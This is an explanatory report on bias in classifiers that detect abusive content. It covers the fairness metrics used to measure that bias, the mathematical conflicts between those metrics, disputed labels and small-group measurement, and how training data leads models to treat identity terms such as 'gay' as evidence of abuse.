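# Bias in classifiers that detect abusive content, and continuous evaluation to find it

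## What abuse classifiers do and how they can be biased

An abuse classifier is a model that scores or labels content as abusive. Social media platforms use these models to find hate speech, harassment and threats in posts and comments. AI companies use them to check what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots produce. The models sometimes flag acceptable content, which is called over-moderation, and sometimes miss abuse, which is called under-moderation. In this report, a classifier is biased when these errors affect some groups of people more than others. For example, it may flag one group's harmless posts more often than another's, or miss a larger share of the abuse aimed at women than of the abuse aimed at Muslims.

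Automated moderation began with cruder tools, such as spam filters, lists of banned words and software that recognises copies of known illegal images, according to a 2026 history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content that the company removed before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic cut the human moderation workforce just as social media use surged, and platforms kept the automation they had brought in to fill the gap. EFF criticises automated moderation but acknowledges its main benefit, that it spares human moderators some of the horrific material they would otherwise have to view.

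Volume is the other reason for it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. A model that wrongly flags only one harmless post in a thousand makes a million mistakes for every billion harmless posts.

### What counts as abuse

Abusive language has no agreed definition. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) sorts it by whether it attacks a particular person or a group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Implicit abuse may contain no offensive word, as when people used "skypes" as code for a slur about Jews and "Google" for one about African Americans.

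Definitions of hate speech vary. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service limits the label "hate" to content that promotes hate based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and classes hateful content about chess players as harassment. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) collects definitions from hate speech datasets, which differ on who can be a target. One covers hostility towards anyone because of actual or perceived innate characteristics, while another covers only vulnerable or marginalised groups and excludes men, white people and heterosexuals. A post that abuses men for being men can therefore be hate speech in one dataset and not in the other.

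The rules also have exceptions, and they change. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity, caste and sex. It allows people to quote or answer abuse in order to oppose it, which is called counter-speech, and to use slurs about themselves. An earlier version gave "I hate" and "I can't stand", when aimed at a protected group, as examples of prohibited contempt, but the current list omits them.

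A classifier can only be wrong relative to some rule, so any finding of bias depends on that rule. To apply the rule, evaluators ask people to judge a sample of content and treat each judgement, called the reference label, as correct. Reference labels can also be wrong. Meta's *Precision metric* page acknowledges that labellers sometimes mistake violations for acceptable posts and the reverse, and describes using a second reviewer, with a third to break ties.

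### From a post to a score, a flag and an action

Most abuse classifiers assign each post a numerical score. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a hate speech model that outputs a number from 0 to 1, where a higher number means greater confidence that the post is hateful. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags posts that score above it. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abuse. The operator may choose the threshold based on how many false alarms are tolerable or on how many posts the reviewers can get through.

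Flagging a post and acting on it are different steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether content is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to human reviewers. One model's score can trigger different actions at different thresholds. In TSPA's example, the system automatically removes posts that score over 0.99 and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, notes that there is typically a lag between referral and review, which services manage by using algorithms to decide what reviewers look at first.

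Chatbots work similarly, except that the penalty is a refusal. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* for its hosted OpenAI models grade text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and set the default threshold for hate at "medium". When a prompt or a reply exceeds the threshold, the service blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. OpenAI's moderation service instead returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

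Unequal treatment can enter at more than one point. The model may score one group's harmless posts too high. Even if the scores are tolerable, someone may set the threshold at a level where one group's posts cluster.

### Keyword filters, trained classifiers and prompted models

The simplest tool is a keyword filter, which involves no learning and flags any post that contains a listed word. It flags harmless posts that contain a keyword and misses abusive posts that don't. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) separates these two errors by sorting posts according to whether they contain a slur or profanity and whether they are abusive. TSPA gives the example of Bitche, a French town whose name a model trained mostly on English speakers may mistake for profanity.

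Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which developers label thousands of items as safe or unsafe under a written policy and train a model to reproduce the labels. The policy is not an input to the model. The model infers a boundary from whatever the unsafe examples have in common, so if many of them contain the word "gay", it can learn to treat that word as evidence of abuse. Researchers have heavily audited one such classifier, Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

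The newer approach is to give a large language model the policy and the post and ask for a decision. An operator can then change the rules by editing text, with no retraining. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to work this way. When it released the model in October 2025, it reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform it, and that it was too slow and used too much computing power to run on all content. OpenAI addresses the second problem by having small, fast classifiers select the content that a larger model examines, but any abuse the small classifiers miss never reaches the larger model.

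Putting the policy in the prompt removes one source of bias, because the model doesn't have to guess the rule from uneven examples, but the model may still apply the rule unevenly.

### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Comparing a classifier's decision with the reference label gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is an abusive post that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a harmless post that it flags. A true negative is a harmless post that it leaves alone, and a false negative is an abusive post that it misses. Write TP, FP, TN and FN for the number of each. The quantities used most often are then:

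- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-abusive posts that the classifier flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of abusive posts that it misses. Recall is one minus this rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that are in fact abusive.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all posts that are abusive.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. Both concern wrongful flags, but they have different denominators. The false positive rate is the probability that a harmless post will be flagged, which is the risk faced by someone who writes one. Precision is the probability that a flagged post is abusive when a reviewer opens it. Abuse is rare on most platforms, so precision can be poor even when the false positive rate is low, because a small fraction of the many harmless posts can outnumber all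 the abusive ones.

Companies tend to publish precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These figures cover actions taken, which may follow human review, so they are not the precision of a classifier's raw flags. They are also global averages, so they don't show whose posts were wrongly acted on.

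### Authors, targets and people merely mentioned

These errors can harm a group in three different roles, and confusing those roles leads to mistakes in studies of bias.

Classifiers may wrongly flag posts written by members of a group themselves. The standard case is reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use without hostility although others coined them as insults. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a published suite of short test sentences. The models appeared to wrongly flag harmless sentences more often for some groups than for others, but the differences largely vanished when Wang and Song compared identical sentences with only the group's name changed. They traced the apparent gap to reclaimed slurs, which that comparison leaves out because the suite contains them for only some groups. The models were over-flagging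 a way of talking rather than the mention of a group. Earlier work that Wang and Song cite reports over-flagging of African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Such errors harm the author, who loses a post or an audience. Meta's exception for self-referential slurs gives limited protection because it applies where the speaker's intention is clear, and a line of text on its own often gives little evidence of who is speaking.

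When a group is instead the target of abuse, the damaging error is the false negative, which harms the people under attack. Hy4 Preview, one of the four models, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups. For example, it missed "Women are just so sickening" but caught the same wording about each of the other groups. A second model, DeepSeek Flash, had a gap of 4.4 points. Both models scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless items that a model classifies correctly. Most buyers would consider that score a pass.

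Bias can also affect the people a post mentions. An identity term is a word that names a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and a classifier may treat the word as a sign of abuse. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its category for gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One text that the detectors wrongly flagged began by calling gay people awesome. Such errors burden people who write about the group, often its own members, and people looking for what they wrote.

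The count of 508 needs caution. Becker and colleagues used a language model to label the texts they generated, and their method yields only 486 texts per group, so the number cannot come from that set alone. They also found that the problem did not arise in the original study's results, and attributed it to the thresholds they had chosen. The count is therefore weak evidence about Perspective as its customers use it, but it is a good illustration of how much a disparity can depend on the choice of threshold.

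The same group can occupy all three positions. TSPA points out that posts discussing hate speech share much of their vocabulary with hate speech, so the people who are abused most often are also more likely to write posts that are hard to classify. They can lose their posts to false positives while the abuse they are describing stays up.

### How good averages can conceal unequal errors

A hypothetical platform has 100,000 posts, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. In each group, 1% of posts are abusive, and the classifier catches 90% of them. Only its false positive rate differs between the groups, at 1% of A's harmless posts and 3% of B's.

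| | Group A | Group B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive, flagged (TP) | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Abusive, missed (FN) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged (FP) | 891 | 297 | 1,188 |
| Harmless, left alone (TN) | 88,209 | 9,603 | 97,812 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Precision | 48% | 23% | 43% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 96.9% | 98.7% |

The classifier flags group B's harmless posts three times as often as group A's, even though its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98.7% and its overall false positive rate is only 1.2%. Group B writes a tenth of the harmless posts but receives a quarter of the wrongful flags. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, about half of the posts it removes from group A are harmless, compared with more than three quarters of those it removes from group B.

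The averages look good partly because group A supplies nine tenths of the posts, so overall rates mostly reflect its lower error rate. Abuse is also rare, which makes accuracy a poor measure. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate here, more accurate than the one in the table. The problem is visible only when rates are calculated separately for each group. Formal fairness criteria specify which of these rates should be equal, but the criteria can conflict.

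### Why a test before launch may not settle the matter

A single test before launch can be too small to measure those separate rates reliably. A random sample of 2,000 posts from this platform would contain only about 200 by group B. At a 3% false positive rate, the operator would expect six wrongful flags among them, compared with two at group A's rate, and chance can easily produce or erase that difference. The sample would also contain about two abusive posts by group B, far too few to estimate recall.

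A larger test would fix that, but it would not fix drift, which is change over time in the content, the groups, the rules or the model that alters error rates. TSPA considers some decay inevitable for models that detect hate speech, because the speech keeps evolving. The rules also change, as Meta's revisions to its policy show. The model can change too, even if its users do nothing. OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

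A deployed system can also reinforce its own errors in a way that tests run before deployment cannot detect. According to TSPA, a biased model scores certain content as more likely to break the rules, which moves that content to the front of the review queue. The resulting decisions then become training data and strengthen the same bias in the next model.

Continuous evaluation means repeatedly measuring a deployed classifier's errors on new samples of its live decisions. In each round, people label the sample under the current rules, and the evaluator recomputes the error rates for each group. The sample must include posts the classifier did not flag, because any abuse it missed is among them.

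EFF wants companies to audit their automated systems regularly for bias, with particular attention to marginalised communities and languages with little training data. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company continuously evaluates every model in use, tracking accuracy and watching for unexpected changes, but it gives no error rates by group. Overall accuracy can change very little even when errors affecting one group rise sharply. If group B's false positive rate in the example had started at 1% and later tripled, the platform's overall accuracy would have fallen from 98.9% to 98.7%.

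## Measures of unequal error and the conflicts between them

Once an evaluator has error rates for each group, someone has to decide which rates should match across groups. Computer scientists have proposed several fairness criteria for this, mostly for decisions about loans, jobs and bail. Each requires some probability to be the same for every group. In the table, "abusive" and "harmless" refer to the reference label.

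| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | In counts |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(flagged) | (TP + FP) / all posts |
| Equal false positive rates | P(flagged, given harmless) | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal opportunity | P(flagged, given abusive) | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Equalized odds | P(flagged, given harmless) and P(flagged, given abusive) | FP / (FP + TN) and TP / (TP + FN) |
| Equal precision | P(abusive, given flagged) | TP / (TP + FP) |
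| Calibration within groups | P(abusive, given score s), for every s | abusive posts scoring s / all posts scoring s |

### What each criterion demands

Statistical parity requires a platform to flag the same share of every group's posts, however much abuse each group writes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this doesn't ensure fair treatment. A platform could satisfy the criterion by flagging the abusive posts of one group and an equal share of randomly chosen posts from another. A perfect classifier would also violate the criterion whenever a larger share of one group's posts was abusive.

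Equal false positive rates protect people who write harmless posts. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) chose this criterion for a Google classifier that penalises content for breaking a product policy. They decided against calibration because it did not reflect what users experience. The original model's false positive rate was 5.3 times as high for one group of users as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as high for a second group.

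Researchers use "equal opportunity" for two different measures. Hardt and colleagues defined it for decisions where the positive outcome is desirable, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. In abuse detection, the positive outcome is a flag, which penalizes the post's author. Applied literally, their formula requires equal recall, so the classifier should catch the same share of attacks on women as of attacks on Muslims, which protects the targets of abuse. Beutel and colleagues and Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) use the name for equal false positive rates, because the desirable outcome for an author is that the post stays up. A claim that a moderation system satisfies equal opportunity therefore means little unless the company says which rate it compared. Equalized odds requires both rates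 to match across groups.

Equal precision, also called predictive parity, is useful to whoever acts on the flags. If 80% of flagged posts are abusive in each group, a reviewer has no reason to trust the flags on one group's posts less. Calibration requires posts with the same score to be equally likely to be abusive in every group, so an operator can set one threshold and know that a score means the same for everyone. A stricter version requires the score to be a true probability, so that 80% of posts scoring 0.8 are abusive in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal precision at a given threshold. This can happen when one group's flagged posts score just above the threshold and another's score far above it.

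A classifier can also easily be calibrated while ignoring information that would help it judge individual cases. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that rates applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated for every racial group even though it refuses creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods where defaults are common. An abuse classifier could similarly be calibrated if it gave every post containing "gay" the same score, equal to the share of such posts that are abusive, but that score would not distinguish the abusive posts from the harmless ones.

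### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both races. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats this as a disagreement between two theories of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, traces the mathematical observation behind the conflict back at least to 1976.

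Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right by linking the rates in one equation. Take a group with N posts, of which a share p is abusive. The classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of the abusive posts, so TP = N × p × (1 − FNR). It flags a share FPR of the harmless posts, so FP = N × (1 − p) × FPR. Writing PPV for precision, the ratio of wrongful to correct flags is FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Substituting the two counts and solving for FPR gives:

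FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For any classifier, if two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group writes 10,000 posts, and the classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 5% |
| Abusive posts | 1,000 | 500 |
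| Abusive posts flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Someone in group A who writes a harmless post is about twice as likely to have it flagged as someone in group B. The operator could equalise the false positive rates by letting group B's rise to 2.2%, but if recall stayed the same, group B would receive about 111 more wrongful flags and its precision would fall to about 65%, with no benefit to group A. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) equalised error rates in a similar way. It used calibrated scores and two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for the lower-prevalence group raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, equal to the other group's.

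The conflict arises only when the prevalence of abuse differs between groups. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, 1% of each group's posts were abusive, so the conflict cannot justify flagging one group's harmless posts three times as often.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with no threshold applied. They considered three conditions: strict calibration within groups, the same average score for harmless items in every group, and the same average score for abusive items in every group. All three can hold only if abuse is equally prevalent in every group or prediction is perfect.

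To see why, let x be the average score of abusive posts and y the average score of harmless posts, with each average the same in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score over all posts equals the prevalence p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have the same prevalence. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem applies to human moderators as well as models.

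Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners rarely need exact equality. If small gaps are tolerated, many models can have nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups, even when prevalence differs moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use.

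That is less reassuring for moderation, where false positive rates are often already low. The gap in the table is little more than one percentage point, but it doubles group A's risk of a false positive. When precision and recall are equal across two groups, the ratio between their false positive rates equals the ratio between their odds of abuse, p/(1 − p), and doesn't shrink as abuse becomes rarer. An evaluator who reports only the difference in percentage points can make a large disparity look negligible.

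### Measures built for toxicity models

Researchers at Google's Jigsaw unit developed measures for cases where nobody knows who wrote a comment and the groups are the people it mentions. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, inserted identity terms into template sentences such as "I hate all …" and "I am a … person, ask me anything". This gave them 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They then compared the error rates for each term t with the rates on the whole set:

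- False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over all terms.
- False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR_t|, summed over all terms.

"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" defines two measures, the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference. Each adds up the gaps between a classifier's error rate for each identity term and its overall error rate, so both are zero when the classifier makes errors at the same rate for every term. In the paper's experiment, adding harmless training examples that contained the affected terms cut the false positive equality difference from 74.13 to 52.94. A sum over the paper's 51 terms cannot exceed 51 for one model, so these figures presumably pool the ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

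The sums also depend on how many terms the evaluator includes, and they don't show which groups suffer or in which direction the errors go. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, still recommends them. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation pipeline, instead reports each group's rates and the largest gap between any two groups, on the grounds that a combined score would bring back the averaging problem it was meant to expose.

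Equality differences describe one threshold, but different customers of the same model choose different ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore used the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork. They divide posts into those that mention a given group and "background" posts that don't, and calculate:

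- Subgroup AUC, which compares abusive and harmless posts that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative), which compares abusive background posts with harmless posts that mention the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive), which compares harmless background posts with abusive posts that mention the group. A low value points to missed abuse.

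A model can rank posts perfectly within each group and still treat the groups very differently. Here are invented scores for sixteen posts:

| | Harmless posts | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Mention the group | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 |

In each row, every abusive post outscores every harmless one, so the AUC within each group is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes no mistakes on background posts but flags three of the four harmless posts that mention the group. Raising the threshold to 0.78 clears those posts but misses half of the abusive background posts. No single threshold separates abusive from harmless posts in both rows. The BPSN AUC reflects this problem. It is 0.81 because only 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order.

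An early version of Perspective had an extreme form of this fault. Borkan and colleagues found a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43 on template sentences containing "homosexual". The model separated toxic sentences with that word from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it scored a harmless sentence with the word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. A later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

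The three AUCs replaced an earlier single measure, pinned AUC, which mixed a group's comments with a general sample. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that pinned AUC could overstate or understate bias when abusive comments were more common in some groups than in others.

AUCs can also miss bias, because they indicate whether a good common threshold exists, not whether the operator is using it. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, posts that mentioned a group scored consistently higher than others, but all the AUCs were at least 0.99 because a well-placed threshold could still separate abuse from harmless posts. To detect such shifts, they added the average equality gap, which is one half minus the probability that a background post outscores a post with the same label that mentions the group. The gap is zero when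 neither kind of post tends to score higher and 0.5 when the group's posts always score higher. It was 0.42 in the simulation.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) shows that a high overall AUC can hide large differences in error between groups. A model trained on public online comments had an AUC of 0.940 and misclassified 5.35% of comments at a threshold of 0.5. Its error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments that mentioned white people than on comments that mentioned no identity. The gap was 16.5 points for comments about gay people and 3.8 points for comments about Christians. Surana then retrained the model to reduce such gaps, and the BPSN AUC for comments about white people rose from 0.780 to 0.884. However, the retrained model scored 3.8% of the harmless comments about white people above 0.99, while the original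 scored none that high. A platform that automatically removes posts above that score would therefore have wrongly removed more of these comments with the retrained model.

### Does differing prevalence excuse unequal error rates?

Supporters of equal error rates argue that people who write harmless posts have done nothing to deserve a higher risk of losing them. Critics object mainly that unequal rates can arise without any unfair treatment. Suppose that 100 of group A's 1,000 posts and 50 of group B's 1,000 are borderline, each with a 60% chance of being abusive, and the rest are clearly harmless. An operator who flags every borderline post treats equally risky posts equally, and precision is 60% for both groups. Yet the false positive rate is 4.3% for A and 2.1% for B, because A has more borderline posts. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. To equalise the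 rates, the operator would have to leave up some of A's borderline posts while flagging equally risky ones from B, or flag some of B's clearly harmless posts.

Long goes further and argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. On this view, fairness depends on the operator setting a threshold that gives proper weight to everyone's interests, and on scores being calibrated so that the threshold means the same for each group.

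Prevalence differs greatly between groups in abuse detection data. In the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, raters judged 8% toxic overall, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. By Chouldechova's equation, a classifier with the same precision and recall for comments that mention gay people as for comments overall would wrongly flag harmless comments that mention gay people at about 4.6 times the overall rate.

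One reply is that the objection assumes accurate scores, which abuse classifiers often lack. In Surana's original model, the average gap between the score and the actual share of toxic comments was 1 percentage point for comments that mentioned no identity, but 4 to 14 points for the eight identity groups. Sampling noise inflates that measure in small groups, and the highest figure comes from only 83 comments about Jewish people. Even so, the model appears to fail Long's own test of calibration. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, infra-marginality shrinks as a classifier becomes more accurate. Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of poor predictions onto the decision-maker, who can improve them and then has an incentive to do so.

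Another reply is to measure how much of the gap borderline posts explain. Beutel and colleagues compared false positive rates only among items that human raters had given similar average scores. The affected group did have more items close to the policy line, but this explained only part of the gap. Wang and Song went further and compared identical sentences. Chouldechova's equation offers a rougher check. If precision and recall are equal across groups, prevalence alone can explain a false positive rate 5.3 times as high only if the group's odds of breaking the rules are also 5.3 times as high.

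The objection is even weaker when the groups are people mentioned in posts. Comments about gay people are more often toxic largely because other people use them to attack gay people. If prevalence justified a higher false positive rate, someone who writes a harmless comment about being gay would be more likely to have it wrongly flagged because of what the attackers write.

### Errors that do unequal harm

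A missed death threat and a missed insult raise the false negative rate by the same amount, so two groups with equal rates may suffer very different harm. The effect of an error also depends on how the platform uses the score. Dixon and colleagues imagine a website that holds all comments for review and checks the highest-scoring ones first. A model that scores comments containing the word "gay" too high would then get the harmless ones published sooner than other harmless comments.

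This is a good reason to choose the measure according to the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. The closest equivalents in moderation are, respectively, a filter that only sends posts to reviewers, a system that removes posts automatically, and a scoring service whose customers set their own thresholds. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes a similar distinction in hiring, where precision matters more to the employer and error rates matter more to people deciding whether to apply or to invest in skills. People deciding whether to post are in a similar position to people deciding whether to apply.

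Evaluators can also calculate the rates separately for each level of severity, although this leaves fewer posts in each category.

### Disputed labels

All of these measures except statistical parity treat the reference label as correct. Suppose labellers mistake 300 of 10,000 harmless posts in African American English for abuse, and a classifier flags exactly those 300. Its measured false positive rate is zero and its precision is perfect. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same problem in criminal justice, where police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests overstates the risk for Black defendants. They see no easy solution. Beutel and colleagues assumed that their raters were unbiased, and acknowledged that this was hard to check.

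People can also disagree about whether a comment is toxic without anyone being mistaken. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulated moderation by randomly assigned people and measured how toxic each demographic group found the comments before and after removals. Over 2,000 runs per estimate, unequal representation among the moderators left some groups less protected than others from comments they themselves found toxic. A classifier could reproduce that inequality even if its error rates, measured against one panel's labels, were equal across groups.

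An evaluator can recalculate each measure using labels from different groups of people. If a disparity appears with every set of labels, disagreement about the labels doesn't explain it. If it appears with only some sets, the platform has to decide whose judgement its rules should follow, and no fairness criterion can settle that.

### Small and overlapping groups

Errors, especially missed abuse, are hardest to measure for small groups. Too few of the comments about Black, Muslim, Jewish or gay people were toxic for Surana to calculate a stable BNSP AUC, so missed abuse went unmeasured for these four groups, which receive a great deal of abuse.

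Noise can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. When evaluators compare many groups, some pair will differ widely by chance, so *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* reports its largest gap with a significance test that corrects for the number of comparisons. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), all then at Twitter, showed that many summary measures of disparity are too high on average. Even if the groups' true rates are identical, their sampled rates will vary, and the measures count that variation as disparity. When Lum and colleagues corrected for this on one real dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer were. Dixon and colleagues' equality differences are vulnerable to the same problem because they add up absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

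Evaluators who study authors often have to guess each author's group, and the guesses tend to be worst for small groups. For example, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports that a common method of inferring race from surname and address had an AUC above 0.9 for most groups, but 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest.

People also belong to more than one group. Surana counted each comment under the first identity it mentioned, so a comment about Black women could count towards Black people or women, but not both. Beutel and colleagues had too little demographic data to examine combinations. Merging small groups into larger ones gives steadier numbers but can hide the people worst affected. It is better to publish the number of posts behind each rate and a range of uncertainty, and to keep collecting data. A wide range that includes zero for the difference between two groups is not evidence that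 a classifier treats them equally.

### How often published studies test for fairness

Most published studies of hate speech detection do not fully report a fairness analysis. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, fewer than the 44.6% that reported computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a fairness evaluation. The review counts any analysis of fairness or bias, so the share of studies that give false positive and false negative rates for each group may be even lower.

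## Studies of training data and annotators

A trained classifier reproduces patterns in its training data, so researchers looking for the causes of unequal error have mostly examined that data. The best-known studies, published from 2017 to 2022, explain errors in older models trained on public collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments. Newer studies have only partly tested whether prompted language models have the same faults.

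### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

Developers usually collect posts by searching for likely abuse, often by keyword, because a random sample would contain very little of it. Annotators then read each post, typically without knowing who wrote it, and label it under written instructions. The developers merge the annotators' answers into one label per post, and training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest models every word has a weight, which rises if annotators labelled most of the posts containing that word as abusive. The finished model applies those weights to every new post, including kinds of post missing from the collection.

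Dixon and colleagues showed this happening with identity terms by counting how often 51 of them appeared in the 127,820 Wikipedia comments used to train an early toxicity model. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in them. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 6% of those containing "heterosexual", and a model that flagged every comment containing "gay" would have been right more often than wrong.

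A neural network that scored comments for toxicity gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". It could in principle have used the surrounding words, but its training data contained too few harmless comments with the word "gay" for it to learn that the word alone does not make a comment toxic.

A classifier can be biased even if the annotators make no mistakes. Google's developer lesson *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a toxicity model whose makers had checked the annotators' labels for accuracy. Users still found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. A second audit showed that most training comments with those terms really were toxic. The bias came from which comments the developers had collected, so better labelling would not have removed it.

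### Datasets dominated by a topic or an author

Collecting training data by searching for abuse can also make a classifier treat ordinary words as signs of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six public datasets, including a much-used one that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had built from tweets matching 17 search terms. Many of its sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "sport". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most about 5% were abusive.

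The Waseem dataset also had very few abusive authors. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising one person's style or favourite subjects.

Standard tests don't reveal these faults, because developers usually test a model on posts held back from the same dataset. Wiegand and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The classifier trained on the Waseem dataset scored 80.5 on other tweets from that dataset, but only 53 to 62 on the five other datasets. Classifiers trained on the two large datasets that began with random samples lost only a few points when tested on each other's data.

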